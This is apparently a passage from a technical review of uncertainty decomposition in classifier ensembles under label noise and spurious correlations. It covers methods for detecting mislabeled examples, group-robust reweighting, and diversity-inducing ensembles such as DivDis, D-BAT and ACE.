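De Jong and colleagues ran the test on four datasets: CIFAR-10, the small clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, chemical measurements of wines, and brain recordings of people imagining movements. Each ensemble had ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers shuffled the labels of 0 to 100 percent of the training examples, in steps of 10 percentage points.

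At each noise level, they recorded the average epistemic score and the error rate, which stands in for the amount of randomness added. The table shows the correlation between the two across noise levels, which would ideally be 0.

| Dataset | Gaussian logits | Entropy decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.312 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.994 | 0.561 |
| Wine | 0.972 | 0.700 |
| Brain recordings | 0.990 | 0.932 |

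With Gaussian logits, which estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, the score meant to measure epistemic uncertainty rose almost exactly in step with the noise. The entropy decomposition did better on every dataset, though only slightly on the brain recordings, a small dataset that was already noisy. Added noise could also lower the epistemic score. When de Jong and colleagues drew the ensemble members from a single network by randomly switching off some of its units (MC dropout), the entropy-based score on the wine data fell as noise rose, with a correlation of −0.873.

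ImageNet is too large for this many retrainings, so the experiment on it used three networks, four noise levels from 0 to 75 percent, and a single run. The epistemic score's correlation with error was only 0.015. Two other measures of disagreement, calculated on the same kind of ensemble, did much worse, with correlations of 0.635 for the variance of the members' probabilities and 0.687 for a pairwise distance between their predictions. These results fit the earlier algebra, in which mixed labels increase the variance and the curve of the entropy cancels the increase. They are also a reason to prefer the epistemic score to pairwise distances when labels may be noisy.

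The aleatoric term was less reliable. It should have stayed constant when de Jong and colleagues shrank the ImageNet training set instead of corrupting its labels, but its correlation with error had an absolute value of 0.947. A high aleatoric term is therefore weak grounds for dismissing a disagreement as label noise.

### What a flat average can hide

The score can change a lot even when its correlation with the error rate is near zero. If the error rate rises in equal steps over four noise levels and the average scores are 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, the correlation is exactly zero even though the score doubled before falling back. Something like this may have happened on CIFAR-10, where the score fell once all the labels were random. Conversely, a score that rises steadily but only from 0.100 to 0.103 has a correlation of 1.

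The average can also stay flat while individual scores change a lot. For example, 1,000 test photos might each score 0.030 before noise is added. If the noise raises 20 of them to 0.495, the score of photo C (the camel much like a mislabeled one), and lowers the rest to about 0.0205, the average stays the same, but a detector that picks the highest scores would now pick those 20. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that good separation across a whole dataset doesn't guarantee it for single inputs.

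The epistemic score also shouldn't necessarily stay flat as label noise is added. Noise lets more classifiers fit the labels about equally well, so we know less about which one is right.

Noise can also hide a real ambiguity. Suppose half of the members classify by animal and half by background, all perfectly calibrated to symmetric label noise with rate η. For an image of a cow on sand, the first half give "cow" a probability of 1 − η and the second half give it η, instead of 1 and 0, because even a correct rule matches the recorded label only a fraction 1 − η of the time.

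| Noise rate η | The two groups' probabilities for "cow" | Epistemic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 and 0.0 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.368 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.193 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.082 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.020 |

The members disagree about the concept equally in every row, but at η = 0.4 their score is only four times the 0.005 that 100 labels per member would produce with no rival concept. The noise experiments can't show how serious this is in practice. They used ordinary test sets without a planted rival concept, so they test for false alarms but not for missed ambiguities.

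### Pretrained networks respond differently

Many developers finetune a pretrained network instead of training one from scratch. De Jong and colleagues finetuned three copies of a network pretrained on ImageNet, using CIFAR-10 labels with varying amounts of noise. The epistemic score was much smaller than in the networks trained from scratch, but it followed the noise closely. The paper's table gives a correlation of 0.985, compared with 0.312 for those networks. (The text gives 0.985 for the other kind of leakage, where the table gives 0.904, but both are close to 1.) They conclude that results don't carry over between pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch. However, the finetuned ensemble also had a different architecture and three members instead of ten, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

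Toure and Stephens reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They didn't train separate networks. They learned a probability distribution over the weights of one network and drew 50 members from it. They replaced 10 to 50 percent of the training labels with random ones, then compared how fast the two kinds of uncertainty rose on a clean test set. If *E*(α) is the average epistemic score with a share α of labels replaced, and *A*(α) is the average aleatoric term, their ratio is

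*R* = [(*E*(α) − *E*(0)) / *E*(0)] ÷ [(*A*(α) − *A*(0)) / *A*(0)].

If the aleatoric term doubles, *R* is 0.04 when the epistemic score rises by 4 percent and 1 when it also doubles. Toure and Stephens treat values of *R* above 0.3 as substantial contamination.

For their main comparison, they used a "low-rank" distribution, which restricts how the weights can vary together. When they trained the whole network, the size of *R* never exceeded 0.040 on CIFAR-10 or 0.023 on Fashion-MNIST. When they froze a pretrained network and trained only a new final part on CIFAR-10, it ranged from 0.74 to 1.83. The pretrained network is ResNet-18 in the paper's description of the setup, but ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same type, in the results table and the appendix.

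These ratios exaggerate the difference, because *R* depends heavily on the score with clean labels. With the frozen network and the low-rank distribution, replacing half the labels raised the average epistemic score from 0.0045 to 0.047 nats. With an unrestricted distribution on the same network, the score rose from 0.039 to 0.072 nats. The increases are similar, at about 0.04 and 0.03 nats, but *R* is 0.737 in one case and 0.026 in the other.

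Toure and Stephens chose a relative measure because the low-rank restriction shrinks all the scores, which makes absolute changes hard to compare. That's reasonable, but it means a large *R* can come from a baseline near zero. On CIFAR-100, the low-rank baseline was about nine times as high, and *R* with a frozen network fell to between 0.05 and 0.37, so freezing the network is not enough to produce the worst ratios. Toure and Stephens say their CIFAR-10 comparison isolates the effect of how the network was trained, but the network they trained from scratch was also much smaller.

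These results are relevant to ensembles built as several heads on one pretrained network, because drawing many versions of the final part on top of frozen features is close to giving one network many heads. In one such setup, label noise alone multiplied the average score by ten, so a score threshold chosen on clean data would produce many false alarms on noisy data. But none of these experiments included heads that training pushes apart on the target data, as DivDis does. They are a reason to run the noise test on such a system, but not enough evidence to predict the result.

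### Did the networks memorize the flipped labels?

The low leakage in networks trained from scratch seems to conflict with photo C, where memorized labels produced a high epistemic score. We should check whether the tested networks had fitted the flipped labels, but neither paper reports this for its noise experiments, so we have to infer it from other evidence.

Most of the evidence suggests that the CIFAR-10 networks in de Jong and colleagues' ensembles hadn't memorized the noisy labels. Each network had three convolutional layers and roughly 100,000 weights, and was trained with dropout, which makes memorizing harder. Such a network would have trouble fitting 50,000 random labels. The networks' predictions also became less confident as noise increased, whereas networks that fit every label tend to make confident predictions even when noise is high.

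At 100 percent noise, the epistemic score dropped, as we would expect if the networks had all learned that any label was about equally likely. Networks that had memorized completely random labels should make confident, conflicting predictions on new images, which would give a very high score.

The size of the scores supports the same conclusion. With two classes and 20 percent noise, the average epistemic score would rise from zero to about 0.42 nats if many members copied wrong labels independently and were as confident as the members on photo A. The highest CIFAR-10 averages that Toure and Stephens report are far below that. Members drawn from a single trained network might all copy the same wrong labels and so not disagree, but then the aleatoric term would have stayed low too, and in the networks trained from scratch it rose much faster than the epistemic score.

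So the findings probably don't conflict. The good results come from networks that seem to have learned how noisy the labels were, and in that case the algebra implies a flat score. They don't show that the score stays flat when large networks train until they match every label. A direct test would be to train one ensemble on noisy labels and measure, at each stage, the epistemic score and the share of flipped labels that its members have fitted.

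### Faces that divide annotators

Random flips imitate real labeling problems poorly, because real problems concentrate on particular inputs. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, used photos of faces that ten people had each labeled with one of eight emotions. They finetuned five copies of DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, on the majority label for each face. For each of 3,563 test faces, they compared the ensemble's uncertainty with the share of annotators who disagreed with the majority label.

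The rank correlation with annotator disagreement was 0.657 for the aleatoric term and 0.586 for the epistemic score. The difference is small but probably real, since the 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap. A score unrelated to annotator disagreement would have a correlation close to zero.

Inoshita and Ueno want to use the two terms to decide how to handle each image. Their system rejects images with a high epistemic score as unfamiliar, and is meant to keep ambiguous faces and report them as ambiguous. They tested it on an equal mix of clean and artificially damaged images. With the threshold set to reject 70 percent of the damaged images, the system kept only 18 percent of the ambiguous clean faces. That is more than the 9.8 percent kept using a single network's confidence, but rejecting 70 percent of all images at random would have kept 30 percent. At this threshold, the system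 rejected a larger share of the clean faces that people disagreed about (82 percent) than of the damaged images (70 percent).

This result doesn't prove that the epistemic score is wrong for these faces. De Jong and colleagues argue against using this collection to test the decomposition, because faces that divide people may also be harder for a network to learn. Majority labels could add to the problem, because one person's choice decides the label when ten votes split almost evenly, and a network that memorizes such labels will treat each as certain. Some annotators may also distinguish fear from surprise differently, but the ensemble can't learn this from the majority labels.

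Inoshita and Ueno also froze the pretrained model and sampled different versions of its final part, the head. The resulting epistemic scores were useless and didn't respond to damaged images, which is another reason to be cautious about heads that share fixed features.

### Questions with several right answers

Language models have a form of class overlap too, because many questions have several correct answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, study questions such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", where heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. They group answers that mean the same thing, which turns the problem into classification, and define the model's true epistemic uncertainty as the distance between its probabilities *p* and the correct ones *p*\*:

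KL(*p*\* ‖ *p*) = Σ *p*\*ₖ ln(*p*\*ₖ / *p*ₖ),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The distance is zero when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

If a question has only one correct answer, the formula reduces to −ln *p*(correct answer). Any probability the model gives to other answers is then a mistake, so high entropy always means high epistemic uncertainty. A high epistemic score in an ensemble also means high epistemic uncertainty, because the score can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction. Tomov and colleagues argue that this explains why uncertainty methods have done well on the usual benchmarks, where almost all questions have a single correct answer.

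The guarantee no longer holds when there are several correct answers. Suppose an ensemble has three members, one certain of "heat", one of "fuel" and one of "oxygen". Its epistemic score is ln 3, about 1.10 nats, the highest possible for three answers. Tomov and colleagues estimate the correct probabilities at 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen, so the ensemble's average of one third each is 0.004 nats from that estimate. Each member is overconfident, but their errors cancel in the average. The same could happen with the photos of cows and camels if each member had memorized the labels of different dark photos. The members would confidently contradict one another, while their average stayed close to the true share of cows.

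They also prove that no calculation based only on a model's final probabilities can separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because the same probabilities could be exactly right for one question and badly wrong for another.

Tomov and colleagues built two sets of questions with an estimated correct probability for each answer. For a question about the name of a princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gave 67 and 33 percent. They report that uncertainty estimates from the model's answers, its internal activity or an ensemble of models all did little better than chance on such questions. The counts are a debatable standard, because a model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong but has very high epistemic uncertainty by this measure.

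Tomov and colleagues deliberately leave out questions that are ambiguous because the user hasn't said enough, which are closer to concept ambiguity. An older paper, *MAQA* (2024), compared such questions with questions that have several right answers. Uncertainty scores lost much more of their accuracy on questions with several right answers, which the paper attributes to most ambiguous questions still calling for a single answer. The smaller loss on ambiguous questions doesn't necessarily mean the scores can detect ambiguity, because a model can settle on one reading of an unclear question and answer it confidently and consistently. Its uncertainty score would then be low even though the user may have meant something else.

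## Telling a mislabeled example from a genuine exception

In the noise experiments, the researchers knew which labels they had flipped. In an ordinary dataset, nobody knows which labels are wrong, and some that look wrong may be the most informative. Suppose nearly every source photo shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand, but a few show a cow on sand with the label "cow". These photos are labeling errors if the intended concept is the background, but if it is the animal, they are genuine exceptions to the usual link between animal and background, and so are evidence against classifying by background.

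A person can tell which reading is right, because the word "cow" names an animal. A classifier gets only an arbitrary class number, which fits both readings. Daniels and colleagues remark in a footnote that exceptions to a correlation also look like label bias if you take the other concept as the right one. They don't pursue the point, but it implies that a method that finds wrong labels by their conflict with the rest of the data will tend to find exceptions too, and vice versa.

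### How much evidence an exception provides

Assume symmetric label noise at rate η. If "cow" means the animal, a cow on sand gets the label "cow" with probability 1 − η. If it means a grassy background, the same photo gets that label only by mistake, with probability η. Each such photo therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the animal concept by (1 − η)/η, which adds

ln((1 − η)/η)

nats of evidence. A cow on sand labeled "camel" subtracts the same amount. What matters is the number of *net exceptions*, meaning the cows on sand labeled "cow" minus those labeled "camel".

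If both concepts start out equally plausible, reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes ln 20, or about 3.0, nats of evidence. Noise makes this harder because each net exception provides less evidence. Wrong labels also cancel some of the right ones, so each cow on sand adds only 1 − 2η net exceptions on average.

| Noise rate η | Nats per net exception | Net exceptions for odds of 20 to 1 | Cows on sand needed, on average |
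|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 15 | 150 |

(At η = 0.05, a single exception gives odds of 19 to 1, just short of the target.)

Label noise can therefore preserve a real ambiguity that clean labels would have resolved. With one net exception at η = 0.3, the odds favor the animal over the background by 7 to 3, so in an ensemble that reflected the evidence, seven of every ten members would use the animal and three the background. They would disagree on every new cow on sand. This disagreement is both hypothesis-driven and noise-driven, since the same exception at η = 0.01 would have given odds of 99 to 1. A detector that discarded all disagreement caused by noise would also discard this case.

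The calculation assumes that labeling errors are independent and equally likely on every photo. If one careless annotator labeled all the cows on sand in a single sitting, four exceptions may provide little more evidence than one. Errors can also concentrate on the exceptions, as with the labeler who mistook camels that were lying down for cows. If more than half of the cows on sand have the wrong label, adding more photos makes the background rule look better.

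Ordinary training doesn't do this calculation. A large network can keep the background rule and memorize each cow on sand separately, just as it would memorize a wrong label. Those exceptions then have little influence on how it classifies a new cow on sand.

### How noisy-label methods choose their suspects

Methods for finding wrong labels mostly look for a conflict between the recorded label and the label you would expect from the other examples. *Small-loss selection* measures this conflict by the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the network's probability for the recorded label. You train a network for a while, keep the examples with the smallest losses and distrust the rest. Co-teaching, a popular version, trains two networks and has each one choose the low-loss examples that the other trains on. DivideMix keeps the distrusted examples but discards their labels.

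Suppose the network has learned the background rule and gives any photo of sand a 5 percent chance of being a "cow". A camel on sand mislabeled "cow" and a cow on sand correctly labeled "cow" then both have a loss of 3.0, while a correctly labeled camel on sand has a loss of 0.05. The loss is high for both unusual photos, so it can't be used to tell the mislabeled camel from the cow that is a genuine exception.

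*Confident learning* starts with predictions for each photo from a network that wasn't trained on it. Each class's threshold is the average probability the network gives that class among the photos labeled with it. If photos labeled "camel" get an average "camel" probability of 0.9, a photo labeled "cow" is flagged as possibly mislabeled when its "camel" probability is at least 0.9. Classes that the network predicts less confidently get lower thresholds, which is an improvement over a fixed cutoff, but the cow on sand is still flagged because its "camel" probability is 0.95.

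*Area under the margin* (AUM) is a photo's margin averaged over all passes through the training data. The margin is the logit of the recorded label minus the highest logit among the other classes. For a mislabeled camel, the many correctly labeled camels keep pushing the "camel" logit up, so the margin stays low until the network memorizes the wrong label. The margin also stays low for a correctly labeled cow on sand, because the many camels on sand push its "camel" logit up.

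Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, try to separate these cases by watching what a network forgets. The procedure has three steps:

1. Split the labeled data into two halves and train on one half until the network gets every label in it right.
2. Continue training the same network on the other half only.
3. For each example in the first half, record the point after which the network never gets its label right again.

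When a model trained on one half of the data is then trained on the other half, it quickly forgets the mislabeled examples from the first half, because the second half contains many similar examples with correct labels. It should forget rare examples more slowly, because little in the second half contradicts them. On CIFAR-10 with 10 percent of the labels changed at random, this method ranked a random mislabeled photo as more suspicious than a random correctly labeled one 94 percent of the time. Measures taken during ordinary training did so 58 to 90 percent of the time.

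Maini and colleagues also merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a related photo collection, into 20 classes. Each contained five subclasses, which ranged in size from 32 to 500 photos. The network learned photos from rarer subclasses later, but a subclass's rarity only slightly affected how soon the network forgot its photos. This is good evidence that the method can tell an unusual example from a wrong label.

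The method works less well for the kind of exception that matters here. When the task was to tell horses from airplanes, horses against the sky and airplanes against green backgrounds were among the first photos the network forgot. The likely reason is that these photos, besides being rare, conflict with the other half of the data. That half is full of airplanes against the sky, and training on them pushes the network to label a horse against the sky "airplane", just as it would with a mislabeled airplane. The same applies to cows on sand. Maini and colleagues present the result as a way to discover that a network relies on backgrounds, which can work if someone looks at the forgotten photos before deleting them.

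*Ensemble filters* are the methods most similar to ambiguity detectors. They train several classifiers, usually on different parts of the data, and have each one predict the labels of photos it didn't train on. A majority filter removes a photo when most members contradict its recorded label, and a consensus filter removes it only when all of them do. Both filters count a contradicted label as an error, whereas an ambiguity detector uses disagreement among the members themselves as a sign that the concept may be ambiguous.

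Filtering out suspected label errors before looking for ambiguity can lead an ensemble to agree on the wrong concept. Suppose the source data for a ten-member ensemble includes a photo of a cow on sand, labeled "cow". If five members classify by background, a majority filter keeps the photo, and a detector would flag similar photos in the target data. If eight do, the filter removes the photo, although the detector could still find some disagreement. Retraining without such photos removes the evidence against the background rule, so all ten members may learn it.

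### Cleaning that removes the exceptions

The best recent results on how often cleaning removes correct labels are encouraging. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) checks a trained network's training set for wrong labels, removes the suspected examples and retrains the network. Test accuracy rose in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.6 percentage points on average. In the 11 settings where other methods were also tested, 93.7 percent of the examples it removed were mislabeled, compared with 84.6 percent for confident learning and 75.3 percent for removing the examples with the highest loss.

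On clean labels, the audit removed at most 1.2 percent of the training set, and accuracy changed by at most 0.13 points. But a group of exceptions can be much smaller than that. If cows on sand make up 0.1 percent of both the training and the test photos, an audit could remove every one from the training set and average accuracy would fall by only about 0.1 points. Average accuracy is therefore a poor check on whether cleaning has resolved an ambiguity wrongly.

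*Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (Ahn and Yun, 2022) measured the loss of genuine exceptions during denoising. It used datasets in which an easy feature, such as a digit's color, almost always went with the label, and then replaced some labels with random ones. One dataset began with nearly 5,000 mislabeled examples that followed the correlation. AUM, Co-teaching and DivideMix removed almost all of them, but also removed correctly labeled examples that broke the correlation.

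When Ahn and Yun gave the exceptions 50 times their normal weight during training, the exceptions became easy to learn, so the same methods kept them and still removed the errors. The researchers could weight them this way only because they had built the dataset and knew which examples were exceptions.

The effect on accuracy varied by method. In one test, 1 percent of the training digits did not follow the usual link between digit and color, and 10 percent had random labels. On test digits whose color no longer indicated the correct label, plain training reached 39.2 percent accuracy, compared with 23.9 percent for AUM, 20.5 percent for DivideMix and 41.9 percent for Co-teaching.

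Other work on data cleaning reports the same trade-off without a planted rival concept. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) acknowledges that its method may remove ambiguous but correctly labeled examples, and defends this on the grounds that retraining on the remaining data works better. That may be sensible for someone who wants an accurate classifier on familiar data, but someone who wants to know which concepts the labels fail to rule out would need to keep those examples.

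Retraining without the flagged examples doesn't always work better, either. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) applied three detectors to 870,514 apps. Removing the 7,598 apps that all three flagged barely changed the model's ability to rank apps by risk. Removing the 264,694 that one detector flagged lowered the model's ranking score by 0.023, from about 0.79. The paper attributes the drop to losing useful information along with the errors, and adds that wrong labels in the test set could hide some of the benefit.

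Better-calibrated probabilities solve part of the problem. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) tested small-loss selection, AUM, confident learning and a consensus method, and found that calibration helped these methods distinguish mislabeled examples from examples of rare classes. Rare combinations within a common class are a different case. The dataset can have as many cows as camels but only three cows on sand, and a network can be perfectly calibrated on the source data as a whole yet confidently wrong about those three.

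The usual measures of how difficult an example is don't separate mislabeled examples from genuine exceptions either. Fazla and Hashemi (2026) find in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* that widely used scores depend largely on the misleading feature, such as the background, and indicate little about how hard the animal is to recognize. A clear image of a cow, for example, scores as difficult because the cow is standing on sand. They propose scoring the misleading feature and the animal separately.

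*Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (2026) sets out to check whether correct but difficult examples are over-represented among those a label cleaner flags by mistake. Its difficulty score is related to the score the cleaner uses, so it cautions that the comparison can't establish why the cleaner flagged those examples.

### Rare-group methods that emphasize the errors

Researchers who want classifiers to stop relying on backgrounds divide the data into groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and judge a classifier by its *worst-group accuracy*, its accuracy on the group it handles worst. If nobody has recorded the backgrounds, they look for examples that a biased classifier gets wrong and give them more weight instead of removing them, as cleaning would.

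Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one classifier, collects the examples whose recorded labels it fails to predict, and trains a second classifier on a dataset that repeats those examples many times. With clean labels and a first classifier that uses only the background, the collected examples are exactly the exceptions. Suppose, however, that a dataset of 1,000 photos has 30 cows on sand, no camels on grass and 10 percent symmetric noise. JTT would then collect, on average, 27 correctly labeled cows on sand and 97 mislabeled photos of the ordinary kind. (The other three cows on sand have the wrong label "camel", which the background rule predicts.)

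More generally, if a fraction α of the photos are exceptions, their share of what JTT collects is

α(1 − η) / [α(1 − η) + (1 − α)η],

which is above one half only if α is greater than η. The method works as intended when exceptions are more common than errors. Given estimates that 8 percent or more of real-world labels are wrong, a rare group will often fail that test.

Learning from Failure (LfF) uses a gentler weight. It trains a biased network and a second, less biased one side by side, and weights each example by

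*L*_b / (*L*_b + *L*_d),

where *L*_b is its loss under the biased network and *L*_d its loss under the other. The idea is that an exception should be hard for the biased network and easy for the other, while a wrong label should be hard for both. The table works this out for three photos. It assumes that the biased network again gives any photo of sand a 5 percent chance of being a "cow", and that the second network is 90 percent confident in the true animal.

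| Photo | Recorded label | *L*_b | *L*_d | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel on sand | "camel" | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Cow on sand | "cow" | 3.00 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| Camel on sand | "cow" (wrong) | 3.00 | 2.30 | 0.57 |

The genuine exception gets the most weight, but the mislabeled photo still gets about 1.7 times as much as the ordinary one. This extra weight makes the second network more likely to memorize the wrong label. If the network comes to assign that label a probability of 90 percent, *L*_d falls to 0.11 and the photo's weight rises to 0.97, the same as the genuine exception's.

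Upweighting noisy data can help, but its effect is unpredictable. In the test with 1 percent exceptions and 10 percent random labels, Ahn and Yun found that plain training reached 39.2 percent accuracy, LfF 29.9 percent and JTT 63.2 percent. JTT did well even though errors must have far outnumbered exceptions among the digits it repeated. This may be because the random labels were spread across ten classes, while the exceptions all supported the same rule. On a similar dataset of blurred and otherwise damaged CIFAR-10 photos, JTT did slightly worse than plain training, with 23.8 against 25.4 percent.

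The failures are clearer in methods that relearn only the last layer of a trained network. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) tested two of them with noisy labels. RAD trains a deliberately restricted classifier that should pick up mainly the background, then upweights the examples that classifier gets wrong. SELF relearns the last layer using only the highest-loss examples among those the original network gets wrong. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on Waterbirds, the bird photos in which land or water backgrounds mostly match the bird.

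| Method | No noise | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | 92.8 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| RAD | 91.2 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 19.5 |
| RAD after correcting labels by neighbor vote | 90.9 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 86.9 |
| Upweighting with the true groups known | 91.6 | 90.9 | 88.3 | 84.8 |

We'd expect SELF to collapse at 10 percent noise because of how it chooses examples. The original network had learned from clean labels, so most of its apparent mistakes were mislabeled photos that it had classified correctly. Selecting the examples with the highest losses concentrated these label errors further, and the last layer then learned from mostly wrong labels. Making the network more robust to noise doesn't help, as Stromberg and colleagues point out, because a robust network's predictions also differ from the wrong labels, so the mislabeled examples still get selected. The effect of noise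 also depends on the dataset. RAD lost less than 5 points at 30 percent noise on colored digits, but its worst-group accuracy fell to zero at 20 percent noise on celebrity faces.

Recording the groups by hand avoids the guesswork, but those records can also be wrong. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) analyzes shrinking the common groups to the recorded size of the rare ones. Suppose a set of photos has two animals and two backgrounds, and each rare combination makes up 1 percent of the photos. With correct records, balancing raises each rare combination to 25 percent. If 5 percent of the backgrounds are recorded incorrectly, most of the photos recorded as rare are really common ones, and by the paper's formula balancing raises each rare combination to only 7 percent.

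### Selecting examples without using their labels

The neighbor vote in the table replaces each recorded label with the majority label among the photos most similar to it in the network's internal representation. It works because the errors are scattered, so most of a mislabeled photo's neighbors have correct labels. It also needs cows on sand to be closer to other cows than to camels on sand. If the representation groups photos by background, the vote will treat the exceptions as errors and change their correct labels. Stromberg and colleagues limited this risk by using a network trained on clean labels.

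Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, tested the same correction with noisy labels throughout, and worst-group accuracy at 30 percent noise was 68.9 percent instead of 86.9. They also put all the errors in the rare groups. As the noise rate in those groups rose from 10 to 60 percent, accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1 to 7.5 percent. Above 50 percent, a vote among members of a rare group tends to overwrite the correct labels that remain. The overall noise rate can still be small, so someone who checks a random sample of labels could easily miss the problem.

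Another remedy is to choose examples by the network's uncertainty, which doesn't depend on the recorded label. If a network relies mainly on the background but gives some weight to the animal, a cow on sand provides conflicting cues, so the prediction has high entropy. In a mislabeled photo of a camel on sand, the cues agree, so the network confidently predicts "camel" whatever the label, and the photo isn't selected.

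*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for a linear classifier with many independent two-valued features. The examples with the highest entropy are mostly ones that the misleading features can't classify, and at most a fraction η of them are mislabeled. Among the examples with the highest loss, the mislabeled fraction is greater than η. The paper's method, END, is much more stable than RAD or SELF. Stromberg and colleagues report that its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed between 81.8 and 84.2 percent as label noise rose from zero to 30 percent, although without noise its accuracy was about 8 to 10 points below the others.

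Ahn and Yun arrived at a similar method, DENEB. It trains a biased network only on low-loss examples, so that the network learns mostly the easy correlation. It then draws examples in proportion to the network's entropy on them before applying a noise-resistant training method. This order protects the exceptions because they are already common in the training data when the noise-resistant method reduces the influence of hard examples. On colored digits, DENEB reached 91.8 percent, compared with 63.2 for JTT. The gains were much smaller on more realistic images, from 54.4 to 62.3 percent on photos of people's actions and from 25.4 to 26.1 percent on the damaged CIFAR-10 photos.

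Entropy also has weaknesses. A network that relies only on the background is confident about a cow on sand, so the exception has low entropy and is missed. Oh and colleagues warn about such overconfidence and about memorization, which can raise the entropy of mislabeled examples while the network is learning them. A photo too dark to make out should also have high entropy, so choosing by entropy reduces the confusion between exceptions and wrong labels but introduces confusion between exceptions and class overlap.

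*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) still describes the usual signals for finding exceptions as mixed up with label noise and task difficulty. Its method searches several representations of the data for candidate groups of exceptions and keeps those that also hold up in the representation of the network being corrected. The hope is that a pattern that is hard to separate from noise in one representation will be clearer in another.

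The methods with the most robust results start with some examples whose labels and groups are known to be correct. Jo and colleagues compare each training photo with clean reference photos from the rare groups that share its recorded label. A land bird mislabeled "waterbird" gets little weight because it looks unlike the reference waterbirds. A typical waterbird on water also gets little weight. This method kept worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at 85.3 percent with 30 percent symmetric noise, and at 78.3 percent when 60 percent of the labels in the rare groups were wrong. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also reports only a slight loss with up to 40 percent of the labels wrong in the data it reweights, given a small set with carefully checked groups.

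Both methods need someone to record the background as well as the animal in the clean set. That person must already know that the background is a rival concept, which is what an ambiguity detector is supposed to reveal.

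## Label noise in methods that train classifiers to disagree

An ordinary ensemble can miss a real ambiguity because all its members learn the same easy rule. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE are designed to prevent this by adding a term to the training loss that rewards members for giving different answers on the unlabeled target data. Ideally, the extra disagreement falls on photos like the cow on sand, but label noise and class overlap can make it easier for the members to disagree on other photos.

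### Three ways to reward disagreement

DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains several heads on one shared network. Besides fitting the source labels, it minimizes the mutual information between each pair of heads on the target data,

*I* = Σ *P*(*a*, *b*) ln [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*₁(*a*) *P*₂(*b*)) ],

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is how often head 1 predicts class *a* while head 2 predicts class *b*, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are how often each head predicts each class. This term is zero when the two heads' answers are statistically independent. Heads that always contradict each other don't qualify, because either one's answer reveals the other's. An optional second term keeps each head's overall mix of answers close to a chosen mix, so that no head can simply call every target photo a camel.

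D-BAT, the method of Pagliardini and colleagues, trains separate networks one after another, because training them together proved unstable. The first network only fits the source labels. The second also pays a penalty on each target photo,

−ln [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂ ],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two networks' probabilities for "cow". The expression in brackets is the probability that answers drawn from the two networks differ. The penalty therefore disappears only if the networks confidently contradict each other on every target photo.

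ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, trains the heads to disagree on only some of the target photos. It ranks the photos by *p*₁(1 − *p*₂), the probability that head 1 answers "cow" and head 2 answers "camel", and selects the top *k*. It then trains the heads as if those answers were correct labels, with a loss of −ln *p*₁ − ln(1 − *p*₂) on each selected photo. It does the same for the opposite pair of answers, and repeats the selection for every batch. ACE sets *k* from an assumed lower bound on the mix rate, the share of target inputs on which the rival concepts differ.

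Each method's target term is therefore satisfied at a particular level of disagreement. The table shows these levels for the earlier example of 1,000 target photos, of which 20 are like photo A, the cow on sand. The figures are for two confident members and equal numbers of cows and camels.

| Method | Disagreement that satisfies the target term | Photos out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | As much as between unrelated answers | 500 |
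| D-BAT | On every photo | 1,000 |
| ACE | The assumed lower bound | 20, if the bound is right |

The two concepts differ on only 20 photos, so most of the disagreement that DivDis and D-BAT reward would have to fall on photos where the concepts agree. The source loss and a small weight on the target term both limit this disagreement.

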